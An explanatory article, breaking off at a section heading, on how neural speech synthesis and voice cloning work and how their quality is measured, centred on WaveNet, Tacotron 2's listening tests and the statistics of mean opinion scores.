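# Neural speech synthesis and voice cloning: how close they come to human speech

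## What is voice cloning, and how is its quality scored?

Text-to-speech (TTS) software turns written text into spoken audio. Voice cloning is a form of TTS that uses recordings of a particular person to speak new text in that person's voice. Since about 2016, most of the progress in both has come from neural networks, programs that learn to produce speech from many recorded examples. The technology is now used in phone assistants, film dubbing and speaking aids for people who have lost their voices. Criminals use it too. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (Sun, Yang and Lyu, 2026) describes a 2019 fraud in which an imitation of a chief executive's voice cost a British energy company $243,000.

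### From text to sound

A microphone turns changes in air pressure into a changing voltage, and a digital recording stores that voltage as a list of numbers, called samples, taken at equal intervals. The whole list is called a waveform. A recording can only hold frequencies up to half its sampling rate, so speech needs many samples a second. Most of the speech datasets that Azzuni and El Saddik (2025) list in *Voice Cloning* have between 16,000 and 48,000. At 24,000 samples a second, a five-second sentence is 120,000 numbers.

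A network that writes speech directly has to get all of those numbers right in relation to each other. Van den Oord, Dieleman and colleagues (2016), in *WaveNet*, an early neural system that generated audio one sample at a time, wrote the probability of a whole waveform as a product:

p(x₁, …, x_T) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × … × p(x_T | x₁, …, x_T₋₁)

Each audio sample depends on all the samples before it. A 16-bit sample can take 65,536 values, which WaveNet reduces to 256 unevenly spaced levels to make the task manageable. The network predicts one sample, adds it to the input, and predicts the next, tens of thousands of times for each second of sound.

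The patterns in speech also span very different timescales. One cycle of the vocal folds lasts one or two hundred samples, a vowel lasts a few thousand, and the pitch at the end of a sentence may depend on a word spoken a hundred thousand samples earlier. WaveNet could use only the previous 240 milliseconds of audio, so without a separate model to predict the pitch, it sometimes stressed the wrong word.

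Many later systems work in two steps. One network predicts a compact representation of the sound, and a second component turns it into a waveform. The representation is usually a mel spectrogram, which shows how much energy the sound has in each frequency band at each moment. Shen, Pang and colleagues (2017) describe a typical method in *Natural TTS Synthesis by Conditioning WaveNet on Mel Spectrogram Predictions*, which introduced Tacotron 2. They cut the recording into overlapping 50-millisecond windows, starting 12.5 milliseconds apart. They used a Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its frequencies, to measure the strength of each frequency in each window. They then pooled the frequencies between 125 and 7,600 hertz into 80 bands and took logarithms, which narrows the range between quiet and loud.

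The bands are narrow at low frequencies and wide at high ones because human hearing is finer at the low end. A common formula for the mel scale is m = 2595 × log₁₀(1 + f/700), where f is the frequency in hertz. Going from 100 to 200 hertz covers about 133 mels, while going from 5,000 to 5,100 hertz covers about 20. The wide bands lose little because low frequencies matter most for making out words, and high ones mostly carry the hiss of sounds like "s", which a system can reproduce less exactly.

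With these settings, a second of speech becomes 80 columns of 80 numbers, or 6,400 numbers instead of 24,000 samples. The number of prediction steps falls even more, because the first network predicts 80 columns for each second of speech instead of 24,000 samples.

A mel spectrogram leaves out phase, which is the point each frequency has reached in its cycle at a given moment. A vocoder fills in the missing detail needed to build a waveform and produces audible sound. Older vocoders were fixed signal-processing procedures, and a popular one, the Griffin-Lim algorithm, left recognisable artefacts. Neural vocoders learn the conversion from examples. Some newer systems replace spectrograms with codec tokens, which are discrete symbols that a neural audio compressor produces from speech. These systems still need a final component to turn the tokens into a waveform.

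A TTS system first analyses the text. Azzuni and El Saddik describe a stage that can expand "16" to "sixteen" and convert spelling into speech sounds. The system must also produce prosody, the rhythm, stress, pitch movement and pauses of speech, which text mostly leaves open. For example, "You're leaving on Friday" can be a statement, a question or a complaint. A network is trained on recordings that contain many correct readings of similar text, and it has to produce one. Prosody differs from timbre, the quality that makes two people sound different when they say the same word at the same pitch, although a person's habits of rhythm and pitch also help others recognise them.

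Before neural networks, two methods dominated speech synthesis. Concatenative synthesis joined recorded fragments of speech, such as single sounds or syllables, from a large database of one speaker. The words were clear, but listeners could often hear the joins, and the prosody sounded mechanical. As Sun and colleagues point out, each new voice also required recording and preparing a new database, which made personal voices laborious to build. Parametric synthesis used statistical models to generate smooth tracks of acoustic parameters, such as pitch and the shape of the spectrum, which a vocoder turned into sound. It had no joins and needed far less storage, but its models averaged over many examples, which removed fine detail and made the voice flat and muffled.

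### Cloning, conversion and adaptation

Voice cloning and voice conversion both imitate a particular person's voice, but cloning starts from text, while conversion starts from a recording of somebody speaking. A conversion system separates what that person said from how their voice sounds, then rebuilds the utterance in the target's voice. In the design that Sun and colleagues illustrate, it also extracts the pitch of the source recording, so an actor's delivery can guide the result. A cloning system has no recording of the sentence to follow, so it has to produce the prosody as well as the voice.

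Azzuni and El Saddik note that some researchers call any technology that imitates a speaker "voice cloning", while others reserve the term for cases with very little data. Their own definition is replicating a specific person's voice with a TTS system, whatever the amount of data.

There are two main ways to clone a voice. In speaker adaptation, engineers take an existing TTS model and train it further on the target speaker's recordings, which is called fine-tuning. This changes the model's parameters, the numbers it learned in training, either throughout the model or in only one part of it. Each new voice requires separate fine-tuning. When little recorded speech is available, researchers call the task few-shot cloning. Azzuni and El Saddik set the upper limit at five minutes because, they argue, more is hard to obtain in real life.

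Cloning is called zero-shot when the model needs no new training to copy a voice, so its parameters stay unchanged. The user still supplies a reference clip, a short recording of the target speaker, and the model speaks new text in that voice straight away. In one common design, a separate network called the speaker encoder converts the clip into a speaker embedding, a list of numbers, often a few hundred, that summarises how the person sounds. The TTS model then takes the embedding and the text as input.

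### Natural speech in the wrong voice

A cloned voice can sound human but like the wrong person, or it can sound like the right person but have glitches and odd rhythm. Researchers therefore score naturalness, which is how much the clone sounds like human speech, separately from speaker similarity, which is how much it sounds like the person being cloned.

A large listening test by Minixhofer, Klejch and Bell (2025), in *TTSDS2*, shows that one cloning system can sound more natural than another but less like the target speaker. They gave 20 systems from 2022 to 2024 the same reference clips and sentences, and 200 listeners rated the results from 1 to 5. TorToiSe scored 3.22 for naturalness and 2.73 for similarity, while GPTSoVITS scored 2.81 for naturalness and 3.82 for similarity. These differences are well outside the margins of error, so the choice between the two systems depends on whether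 the user cares more about naturalness or similarity. Recordings of the real speakers scored 3.70 for naturalness and 4.37 for similarity to another recording of the same person. Both systems are now old, but researchers still score the two qualities separately. *MELD* (2026), which presents a newer speech model, gave its listeners one task for similarity and another for naturalness.

Another quality is intelligibility, or how easily listeners understand the words, which can rise as similarity falls. In *Acoustic and Perceptual Differences Between Standard and Accented Speech*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026) used three systems to clone the voices of 20 speakers of standard Mandarin and 20 with heavy regional accents. Listeners found the clones easier to understand than the originals, especially for the accented speakers. But they also judged the accented speakers' clones to be less like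 their originals, which a score for intelligibility alone would not have shown.

### Scores from listeners

Early researchers often judged synthetic speech by looking at spectrograms and listening informally. Formal tests came largely from the telephone industry, which needed to know how a line sounded to its customers. Bailly, André and colleagues, in *Hot topics in speech synthesis evaluation*, trace the habits of the field to the Blizzard Challenge, a long-running comparison of TTS systems, and to a standard of the International Telecommunication Union, the United Nations agency for telecommunications. The measures in common use today are these:

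| Measure | Scale | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Mean opinion score (MOS) | 1 to 5 | How natural does a clip sound on its own? |
| Similarity MOS | 1 to 5 | How much does a clip sound like the target speaker? |
| Comparative MOS (CMOS) | −3 to +3 | Which of two clips sounds better, and by how much? |
| MUSHRA | 0 to 100 | How do several versions compare with a reference? |
| Pairwise preference | Share of votes, or a rating computed from votes | Which system do listeners choose more often? |
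| Word error rate (WER) | 0% upwards | Does a speech recogniser find the right words? |
| Cosine similarity | −1 to 1 | How close are two voices in a speaker-recognition network? |
| Equal error rate (EER) | Usually 0% to 50% | How well can software tell the right speaker from others? |
| Predicted MOS | Usually 1 to 5 | What score would listeners probably give? |

For a MOS, listeners hear one clip at a time and rate it as 1 (bad), 2 (poor), 3 (fair), 4 (good) or 5 (excellent). Some tests allow half points. The score is the average of the ratings. Listeners may rate overall quality or another attribute, so readers need to know which one was rated to interpret a MOS. In speech synthesis, it is usually naturalness.

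Because a different set of ratings would give a slightly different average, careful papers add a 95% confidence interval. For n ratings with standard deviation s, the usual formula is

MOS ± t × s / √n

where t comes from a statistical table and depends on n. It is about 2.4 for eight ratings and falls towards 1.96 as the number grows.

Suppose eight listeners rate a system 4, 5, 4, 3, 5, 4, 4 and 3. The ratings add up to 32, so the MOS is 4.0. Four of them differ from 4 by one point, so the squared differences add up to 4. Dividing by n − 1 = 7 and taking the square root gives s = 0.756. Then s/√8 is 0.267, and multiplying by t = 2.365 gives 0.63. The result is 4.0 ± 0.63, or 3.37 to 4.63, which is too wide to tell a fairly good system from an excellent one.

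With 800 independent ratings and the same spread, the interval would shrink to about ±0.05. Shen and colleagues reported similar intervals, between ±0.05 and ±0.10, in real tests with at least eight ratings for each of 100 sentences.

Similarity MOS is calculated the same way, but listeners hear the reference clip and then the clone, and rate how alike they are. In *Shallow Flow Matching for Coarse-to-Fine Text-to-Speech Synthesis* (2025), the scale runs from 1, "not similar at all", to 5, "extremely similar". What the score covers depends on the instructions. *MELD* told its listeners to consider speaking style, emotion and audio quality as well as the voice, so a clone that matches the timbre but not the mood should lose points in that test.

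For a CMOS, listeners compare two clips, usually of the same sentence. The ITU's *Methods for subjective determination of transmission quality* (1996) includes a comparison procedure of this kind. *Do Not Mimic My Voice* (2025), a paper on making cloning systems forget a speaker, uses a scale from −3 (the second system is "much worse") through 0 (no difference) to +3 ("much better"). The CMOS is the average across listeners, and its confidence interval is calculated in the same way as for a MOS. An interval that excludes zero is evidence of a real preference.

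The meaning of the score depends on the direction of the scale and the baseline. *Shallow Flow Matching* gives positive scores when the first clip is better, while *Do Not Mimic My Voice* gives them when the second is. Minixhofer and colleagues compared each system with human recordings, so a zero meant that listeners had no average preference between the system and a person. *MELD* compared other systems with its own model, so a zero meant no average preference between two synthetic voices.

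MUSHRA ("multi stimulus test with hidden reference and anchor") uses a finer scale, on which listeners give each clip a number from 0 to 100. The official document, ITU's *Method for the subjective assessment of intermediate quality level of audio systems* (2015), was written for audio systems in general. According to FORCE Technology's *ITU-R BS.1534-3*, a testing company's guide to the method, the listener gets the labelled reference, all the versions under test, a hidden (unlabelled) copy of the reference and two unlabelled anchors, which are deliberately degraded to fix the low end of the scale. The listener can switch freely between the clips. The hidden reference is also a check on the listener, since someone who rates it poorly is probably not hearing the differences.

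Speech researchers often loosen MUSHRA's rules and call the result "MUSHRA-like". In *No-Shot Text-to-Speech* (2026), a study of how well zero-shot systems reproduce queer and transgender voices, 16 people compared samples from several models with a real recording. They rated each sample from 0 to 100 for similarity to the speaker, rather than for audio quality as in the original standard.

The simplest comparison asks only which clip the listener prefers. Van den Oord and colleagues let their listeners answer "neutral" as well and reported the percentage for each answer. With dozens of systems it becomes impractical to have every listener compare every pair, and a ranking can instead combine many separate votes. One method is the Elo rating, borrowed from chess. It gives each system a number R and assumes that listeners prefer A to B with probability

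1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

A system's rating rises after a win and falls after a loss, and it changes more when the result is a surprise. A lead of 100 points corresponds to winning about 64% of votes. The ratings rank the systems and measure the gaps between them, but they include no reference point for human speech unless the organisers also enter human recordings.

### Scores from software

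Listening tests are expensive and slow, so nearly every paper adds measures that a computer can calculate. *Position*, a paper on text-to-speech evaluation (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), lists word error rate, speaker-embedding similarity and predicted quality as standard practice alongside listening tests.

Word error rate checks the words. A speech recogniser transcribes the synthetic audio, and a program compares the transcript with the text that the system had to speak:

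WER = (substitutions + deletions + insertions) / number of words in the text

If the text is "the train leaves at nine tonight" and the recogniser writes "the train leaves at five tonight", there is one substitution in six words, so the word error rate (WER) is 17%. Extra words also count as errors, so the WER can exceed 100% if the system adds many of them. Character error rate applies the same formula to letters. Neither metric measures whether the voice sounds like the intended speaker, and a flat, robotic reading can score perfectly on both.

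For speaker similarity, a network that has learned to tell speakers apart computes one embedding from the reference clip and one from the clone. The cosine similarity of the two lists a and b is

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ × ‖b‖)

The formula multiplies the two lists number by number, adds up the results, and divides by the product of the lists' lengths. For the lists (3, 4) and (4, 3), this gives 24/25, or 0.96. A value of 1 means the lists point in exactly the same direction. Some papers instead report cosine distance, which is 1 minus the similarity.

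Similarity scores have no universal pass mark. In Azzuni and El Saddik's tables, the early cloning system VALL-E scores 0.58 in one paper and 0.86 in another on similar test material, probably because the papers used different embedding networks. Even two recordings of the same person score below 1. Yang and colleagues allowed for this in their accent study by subtracting the average distance between a speaker's own recordings from the average distance between the recordings and the clones, which leaves the extra distance associated with cloning.

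The equal error rate measures how well speaker-verification software, of the kind a bank might use on the telephone, distinguishes legitimate speakers from impostors. The software accepts a voice if its similarity to a stored recording is above some threshold. Raising the threshold keeps out more impostors but also rejects more legitimate speakers. The equal error rate is the error rate at the threshold where both kinds of mistake are equally frequent. Suppose the software wrongly rejects 12 of 100 legitimate attempts and accepts 3 of 100 impostors at one threshold, and that both numbers are 7 at a lower threshold. The equal error rate is then 7%. Software with a rate of 50% does no better than guessing at random.

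The meaning of a low rate depends on the test's set-up. If the legitimate attempts are clones of the right person and the impostors are clones of other people, a low rate means the clones preserve their speakers' identities. If the clones themselves are the impostors, which the software should reject, better clones raise the rate.

Networks that predict MOS are meant to replace the listening panel. Researchers train them on clips that people have already rated so that they can estimate scores for new clips. MOSNet, from 2019, was an early example, and UTMOS is a widely used successor. Most need only the audio, not a reference recording or transcript, which makes them practical to run on thousands of clips. *No-Shot Text-to-Speech* used UTMOS and a second predictor alongside its human similarity ratings.

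Minixhofer and colleagues' measure, TTSDS2, instead compares a whole collection of synthetic clips with a collection of real ones on features such as pitch, speaking rate and speaker embeddings. For each feature, it calculates R, the distance between the synthetic and real distributions, and N, the distance from the synthetic distribution to the nearest of several kinds of noise. The feature's score is 100 × N / (R + N), so speech equally far from noise and real speech gets 50. The final score averages over the features in groups. Real recordings scored about 93 in the paper's test, because two collections of human speech also differ a little.

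## How close did a single trained voice come to a professional recording in 2017?

In 2017, listeners gave a Google system called Tacotron 2 an average of 4.53 out of 5 for naturalness, and gave recordings of the woman whose voice it had learned 4.58. The Tacotron 2 paper also reports a second test in which listeners preferred the human recordings, so the result depends heavily on how researchers ask the question. Newer designs have since replaced Tacotron 2.

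### WaveNet and the first Tacotron

Tacotron 2 took its method of producing sound from WaveNet. To predict each new audio sample well, WaveNet has to use thousands of earlier ones. Ordinary convolutions, network layers that combine a few neighbouring values at a time, cover only a few more samples with each added layer. If each layer combines two adjacent values, ten layers cover only 11 samples, less than a thousandth of a second.

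Van den Oord and colleagues solved this with dilated convolutions, which skip over values. The first layer combines adjacent samples, the second combines values two steps apart, and the distance keeps doubling until it reaches 512 steps in the tenth layer. Together, the ten layers cover 1,024 samples, or 64 milliseconds at WaveNet's rate of 16,000 samples a second. The network repeats this series of layers to reach further back. The convolutions are also causal, meaning they never use later samples, which do not yet exist when the network is generating speech.

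Training avoids the slow sample-by-sample procedure, because the whole recording is already available and the network can predict all its samples in parallel.

Every 5 milliseconds, WaveNet received a description of the current speech sound and its position in the syllable, word and phrase. Separate networks predicted how long each sound should last and how the pitch should change. Because WaveNet did not read text directly, engineers still needed text-analysis software and a pronunciation dictionary.

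Van den Oord and colleagues trained WaveNet on 24.6 hours of American English and 34.8 hours of Mandarin, each from a professional female speaker. They compared it with Google's best parametric and concatenative systems, built from the same recordings. The test used 100 sentences that were not in the training data, and eight paid native speakers rated each clip. The researchers discarded ratings from people without headphones, roughly 40% of the total.

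| Speech | US English MOS | Mandarin MOS |
|---|---|---|
| Parametric | 3.67 ± 0.098 | 3.79 ± 0.084 |
| Concatenative | 3.86 ± 0.137 | 3.47 ± 0.108 |
| WaveNet | 4.21 ± 0.081 | 4.08 ± 0.085 |
| Recordings reduced to 256 levels | 4.46 ± 0.067 | 4.25 ± 0.082 |
| Original 16-bit recordings | 4.55 ± 0.075 | 4.21 ± 0.071 |

Van den Oord and colleagues publicly announced WaveNet with the headline claim that it had cut the gap to human speech by over 50%. In English, the best older system scored 0.69 points below the recordings and WaveNet scored 0.34 below, which narrowed the gap by 51%. In Mandarin, the gap fell from 0.42 to 0.13, a 69% reduction.

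These percentages are imprecise because each is a ratio of two uncertain differences. Even if the gaps between the older systems and human speech were known exactly, the margins of error on the other scores would allow a reduction of roughly 35% to 67% in English and 43% to 95% in Mandarin. WaveNet was clearly better than the older systems, but the "over 50%" reduction is a best estimate.

Direct comparisons between the systems support the ranking. English listeners preferred WaveNet in 49% of its comparisons with the concatenative system, preferred the concatenative system in 20%, and had no preference in the rest. Van den Oord and colleagues did not test WaveNet against the human recordings in this way.

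A second Google team worked on eliminating the hand-built text analysis. In *Tacotron*, Wang, Skerry-Ryan and colleagues (2017) trained one network to turn letters into a spectrogram, using only pairs of text and audio. They turned the spectrogram into sound with the Griffin-Lim algorithm, which they described as a simple choice they planned to replace. Their system scored 3.82 ± 0.085, slightly above the parametric system's 3.69 and below the concatenative system's 4.09. Tacotron 2 combined a revised version of this network with a WaveNet vocoder.

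### How Tacotron 2 turns letters into sound

The first part of Tacotron 2, the encoder, converts each character of the text into a list of 512 numbers. It passes these lists through three convolutional layers, each spanning five characters, so the numbers for one letter reflect a span of up to 13 characters centered on it. This context matters in English, where the "o" in "cow" and the "o" in "low" sound different. A recurrent layer, which carries information along a sequence from step to step, then processes the sentence in both directions. The encoder outputs one list, h, for each character.

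The second part, the decoder, produces the mel spectrogram one column, or frame, at a time. It needs to know which part of the text it should be speaking at each step, and nobody has labelled the recordings with that information. An attention mechanism learns it. At step t, the mechanism gives every character i a weight α, with the weights adding up to 1, and computes a weighted sum:

c_t = α_t,1 h_1 + α_t,2 h_2 + … + α_t,n h_n

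This sum, called the context vector, mostly describes the characters with the largest weights. A frame covers 12.5 milliseconds of new speech, so a vowel lasting a tenth of a second takes eight frames. The attention has to stay on that vowel for about eight steps and then move on. The system skips words if the attention jumps ahead and repeats them if it slips back. Shen and colleagues reduced this risk by also giving the mechanism a running total of its earlier weights, which shows how far through the text it has gone.

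At each step, the decoder combines the context vector with the frame it has just produced. That frame first goes through a small network called the pre-net, which limits how much information can pass. Shen and colleagues found this bottleneck essential for learning attention. This is probably because neighbouring frames are very similar, so a decoder that saw the whole previous frame could do well in training by nearly copying it and ignoring the text. The pre-net also switches off a random half of its units during generation, so the same sentence comes out slightly differently each time.

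Two recurrent layers then turn this input into the next 80-number frame. The decoder also estimates the probability that the sentence is finished, called the stop token, and generation ends at the first frame where it exceeds 0.5. Finally, a set of convolutional layers called the post-net corrects every frame of the spectrogram using the frames before and after it. Without the post-net, the system's MOS was 4.43 instead of 4.53.

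A modified WaveNet serves as the vocoder and produces 300 audio samples for each frame. It no longer needs linguistic features, because the spectrogram already contains the timing, pitch and sounds. It also depends less on distant past audio. A 12-layer version that covered only 10.5 milliseconds of audio scored 4.48, close to the 4.53 of the full 30-layer version, which covered 256 milliseconds. When Shen and colleagues kept 30 layers but removed the dilation, the network covered only 2.5 milliseconds and the score fell to 3.93.

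### Why the vocoder trained on imperfect spectrograms

Shen and colleagues trained the two networks separately. The obvious way to train the vocoder is to give it spectrograms of real recordings and have it reproduce the recordings. They instead gave it spectrograms predicted by the first network, and this worked better:

| Vocoder trained on | MOS when given predicted spectrograms | MOS when given real spectrograms |
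|---|---|---|
| Predicted spectrograms | 4.526 ± 0.066 | 4.449 ± 0.060 |
| Real spectrograms | 4.362 ± 0.066 | 4.522 ± 0.055 |

The reason is that training the first network minimises the squared difference between its predicted spectrograms and the real ones, which rewards it for predicting an average. If the energy in some band is equally likely to be 2 or 6, depending on how the speaker happens to say a word, predicting 4 gives a squared error of 2² = 4 every time. Predicting 2 gives an error of 0 half the time and 4² = 16 the other half, an average of 8. The network therefore learns to predict 4, even though the speaker never produces that value. Across a whole spectrogram, this averaging blurs fine detail.

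A vocoder trained only on sharp spectrograms from real recordings handles blurred ones poorly. It can learn to fill in plausible detail if it is trained on blurred spectrograms, with the real recordings as targets.

This only works if each predicted frame lines up with the right moment in the recording. If the first network predicted each frame from its own previous ones, its output might be faster or slower than the recording. Shen and colleagues therefore gave it the real previous frame at every step, a technique called teacher forcing, which kept the two in time.

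The table also gives a rough idea of where the remaining error was. Speech produced from real spectrograms by a matching vocoder scored 4.522, no better than the 4.526 for speech generated from text. Listeners in this test did not mark speech down for coming from predicted spectrograms.

### The listening test

For the main test, Shen and colleagues randomly chose 100 sentences from a part of the speaker's recordings they had kept out of training. At least eight crowdsourced workers rated each clip in half-point steps. The team tested each system separately, so no one directly compared the synthetic version of a sentence with the recording.

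| System | MOS |
|---|---|
| Parametric | 3.492 ± 0.096 |
| First Tacotron, with Griffin-Lim | 4.001 ± 0.087 |
| Concatenative | 4.166 ± 0.091 |
| WaveNet with linguistic features | 4.341 ± 0.051 |
| Tacotron 2 | 4.526 ± 0.066 |
| Recordings of the speaker | 4.582 ± 0.053 |

Most of the improvement over the first Tacotron seems to have come from the vocoder. When Shen and colleagues paired their new network with Griffin-Lim, it scored 3.94, about the same as the first Tacotron. With a WaveNet vocoder and the same type of spectrogram, it scored 4.51.

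The scores in this table can only be compared with each other. The first Tacotron scored 3.82 in its own paper and 4.00 here, while what appears to be the same parametric system fell from 3.69 to 3.49. In *Good practices for evaluation of synthesized speech*, a guide for reviewers of research papers, Cooper, Le Maguer and colleagues (2025) warn against comparing MOS values from separate tests for this reason. Listeners, instructions and the other clips in a test all affect the scores.

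### Why two tests gave different answers

The 95% interval for Tacotron 2 runs from 4.460 to 4.592, and the one for the recordings runs from 4.529 to 4.635. They overlap between 4.529 and 4.592. Overlap alone does not settle the matter, because two intervals can overlap slightly even when the difference between the averages is statistically significant. It is better to calculate an interval for the difference itself. If the two sets of ratings are independent, their margins combine like this:

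difference = 4.582 − 4.526 = 0.056

margin = √(0.053² + 0.066²) ≈ 0.085

The recordings therefore scored 0.056 ± 0.085 higher, a range from −0.029 to 0.141. The range includes zero, so the test does not establish whether listeners rated the recordings higher. It also does not show that the two were equal, since an advantage of 0.14 for the recordings would fit the data too. Cooper and colleagues ask reviewers to be cautious about treating "no significant difference" as "equivalent".

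The second test used a comparison mean opinion score (CMOS), in which a negative score meant that the recording sounded better. The average over 800 ratings of 100 pairs was −0.270 ± 0.155. This interval is entirely below zero, so the raters did prefer the human recordings.

A direct comparison can find a difference that separate ratings miss, mainly for two reasons. First, people use the rating scale differently. A strict listener may give good speech a 4 while a generous one gives it a 5, and that variation can hide a small difference between systems. In a direct comparison the same person judges both clips, so strictness matters much less. Second, both clips contain the same sentence, which removes the effect of some sentences being harder to say well.

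Ratings also bunch together near the top of the scale. A listener may give both the recording and the synthetic version 4.5 when hearing them separately, but still notice an odd vowel when hearing them one after the other. Minixhofer and colleagues recommend side-by-side tests when separate ratings are too close together to show fine differences.

The −0.270 result means that the average judgement was about a quarter of a point away from "no preference" on a scale that goes three points in each direction. The 0.056 result is on a different scale, so the two can't be compared directly. Many slight preferences could produce an average of −0.270, and so could a few strong ones. For example, the average would be −0.27 if raters scored 9% of the pairs at −3 and the rest at 0. Raters mostly blamed mispronounced words in their comments, which suggests that occasional failures mattered a lot.

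### How firm the result is

Both intervals are probably too narrow. The usual formula treats every rating as independent, but one person rates many clips, and a strict rater is strict about all of them. When Camp, Kenter and colleagues (2023) repeated 113 of Google's listening tests in *MOS vs. AB*, the new scores differed from the originals by 2.8 times as much as the formula predicted for MOS tests and 1.7 times as much for side-by-side tests.

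If the same factors applied to Tacotron 2, the MOS difference would be 0.056 ± 0.24, which is consistent with a human lead of up to about 0.3 points. The side-by-side result would become −0.270 ± 0.259, an interval that only just excludes zero. This is a rough check, because the tests Camp and colleagues repeated used about 1,000 clips with one rating each, while Shen and colleagues used 100 sentences with several ratings each. But it suggests that the evidence for a human preference was weaker than it first appears, and that the evidence for a near-tie in MOS was much weaker.

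Camp and colleagues also found that side-by-side tests of two systems were more repeatable than comparisons of separate MOS tests. Side-by-side results had a correlation of 0.975 with their repeats, against 0.835 for differences between separate MOS tests. When the two methods disagree about systems of similar quality, as they did here, the side-by-side result deserves more weight.

The choice of raters can matter even more than the choice of test. In *Why We Should Report the Details in Subjective Evaluation of TTS*, Chiang, Huang and Lee (2023) had several groups rate the same clips of human recordings and of a publicly available version of Tacotron 2, trained on a different speaker and paired with a different vocoder. Workers with good approval records on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a crowdsourcing site, rated the human recordings 0.13 points higher than the synthetic speech (3.74 against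 3.61). American raters from another site, Prolific, rated them 1.10 points higher (4.12 against 3.02).

Chiang and colleagues also gave 90 of the Mechanical Turk workers ten pairs of clips, one human and one synthetic in each pair, and asked which sounded more natural. More than half of the workers showed no consistent preference for the human recordings. Either they could not hear the difference or they were not paying attention, and either would shrink the gap between human and synthetic speech in a MOS test.

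The Prolific group had only nine people, so its exact scores may not hold for a larger panel. The results also don't cover Google's own system, which used a different voice and a WaveNet vocoder. But Shen and colleagues used a rating service that they describe as similar to Mechanical Turk, and more careful listeners could have found a gap much larger than 0.056.

### Harder sentences

The main test used sentences from the same collection as the training data. Shen and colleagues also tried 100 sentences that another research team had written for testing TTS systems, and the MOS fell to 4.354. They went through the output by hand and counted the errors:

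| Error | Sentences affected, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Unnatural prosody | 23 |
| Mispronunciation | 6 |
| Skipped word | 1 |
| Failure to stop at the right point | 1 |
| Repeated word | 0 |

Between 23 and 31 of the 100 sentences had at least one error, since some may have had more than one kind. The attention mechanism worked well, skipping one word and repeating none. The system failed to stop only once, on the longest sentence.

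Prosody was the most common problem by a wide margin. The researchers counted 23 cases, such as stress on the wrong word or an unnatural pitch, but they describe these judgements as subjective, so another team might have counted more or fewer. Prosody errors are also harder to fix than mispronunciations. An engineer can correct a word's pronunciation in a dictionary, but the right stress depends on what the sentence means, and Tacotron 2 had learned only from the patterns in one speaker's recordings.

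In the next test, which used 37 news headlines, Tacotron 2's MOS fell further, to 4.148 ± 0.124. The older WaveNet with linguistic features scored 4.137 ± 0.128 on the same headlines, and a side-by-side test found no significant difference between the two systems. Tacotron 2's lead of almost 0.2 points on the speaker's own sentences had disappeared. Raters found its speech more human, but it had trouble with names because it had no pronunciation dictionary to look them up in and had to derive their pronunciation from the spelling.

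These tests show that the system did worse on unfamiliar material. Neither included a human reading the same text, so they can't show how far the system was behind a person, who might also have scored lower on headlines than on ordinary sentences.

In *Tacotron 2*, Google's announcement of the system, Shen and Pang (2017) reported other limits. The system had trouble pronouncing words such as "decorum" and "merlot", and in extreme cases it produced strange noises at random. It could not generate speech in real time, and users could not make it sound happy or sad.

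### The conditions behind the score

Tacotron 2 learned one voice from 24.6 hours of recordings by a professional speaker, almost 300 times the five minutes that researchers now treat as the upper limit for few-shot cloning. It could not copy another voice without new training, although other researchers soon built cloning systems on top of it.

The text was also easier than ordinary writing. Shen and colleagues had spelled everything out beforehand, so the system never had to determine whether "1984" was a year or a quantity, or whether "St" meant "Street" or "Saint". A product that reads web pages or messages aloud must handle such ambiguities constantly, and its mistakes are obvious to listeners however good the voice is.

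Finally, Shen and colleagues point out that the test sentences shared common words and recurring patterns with the training sentences, which may have raised the systems' scores. They argue that comparisons between systems are still fair because all the systems learned from the same data. That is reasonable for comparisons with WaveNet or the concatenative system, but not with the human speaker, whose recordings gain nothing from familiar text. The 0.056-point gap would therefore probably have been larger on unfamiliar text.

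### What replaced it

By 2023, Tacotron 2 had become a baseline for other systems. In that year's Blizzard Challenge, teams built a French voice from 51 hours of audiobooks. Perrotin, Stephenson and colleagues (2023), in *Le Challenge Blizzard 2023*, list Tacotron 2 as one of two benchmarks, with a newer vocoder, HiFi-GAN, in place of WaveNet. Many of the 18 teams used designs that predict how long each sound should last instead of relying on attention to align the speech with the text. Others varied the prosody by sampling from a range of possible readings.

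*The DeepZen Speech Synthesis System for Blizzard Challenge 2023* (2023), a paper from one of those teams, reports that both benchmarks "scored very low". DeepZen's own system scored 4.2 for naturalness, against 4.4 for the recordings. The age of Tacotron 2's design probably explains only part of its poor result. The organisers used a standard version with default settings and gave it plain French spelling, which has many silent letters, while most teams added software to work out the pronunciation.

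Scores also fall as listeners get used to better speech. In *Back to the Future*, Le Maguer, King and Harte (2022) had people rate leading systems from the 2013 Blizzard Challenge alongside modern neural ones. The old systems scored a full point lower than they had in 2013. The neural systems, some of them based on Tacotron, were better but still sounded less natural than the human voice. The system that scored 4.53 in 2017 would probably score lower if tested alongside current systems.

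The field then moved further from Tacotron 2's design. According to *TTSDS* (2024), an earlier version of Minixhofer and colleagues' measure, the newest systems of 2023 and 2024 mostly used networks similar to language models to predict discrete speech tokens instead of spectrogram frames. Some later teams claimed full parity with human recordings. *Voice Mapping of Text-to-Speech Systems* (2026) assumes that current systems can sound convincingly human and examines whether they can reproduce how a voice changes between soft, loud and falsetto speech.

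## How did the first neural systems clone a new voice, and how good were the clones?

In November 2016, Adobe demonstrated VoCo, an audio editor that let a user type a new word into the transcript of a recording and hear it in the speaker's own voice. VoCo needed about 20 minutes of that person's speech. Adobe described it as a research project, not yet a product, according to The Register's *What's that, Adobe?* (2016). Its developer, Zeyu Jin, said in fxguide's *What sorcery is this?* that the demonstration was "not based on deep learning", although many people assumed that it used a neural network.

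*VoCo* (Jin, Mysore and colleagues, 2017) was a refined form of concatenative synthesis. A standard TTS voice first said the new word, then the software searched the speaker's recordings for snippets that matched it and joined them together. To change "sixteen" to "seventeen", for example, it used pieces of "else", "seventy", "want" and "seen". In a test with 40 minutes of recordings per speaker, listeners took the automatically edited sentences for untouched originals 57% of the time for two female voices and 68% for two male ones, but only one word in each sentence was synthetic. VoCo could not produce more than a short phrase, because longer passages would have had the unnatural prosody of the standard voice.

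Neural systems could speak whole sentences in a new voice, and they soon needed much less of the person's speech to do it. Google and the Chinese technology company Baidu worked out the main methods in separate papers in 2018. Their best clones sounded fairly natural, but listeners often doubted that the clone and the original speaker were the same person.

### Three ways to add a speaker

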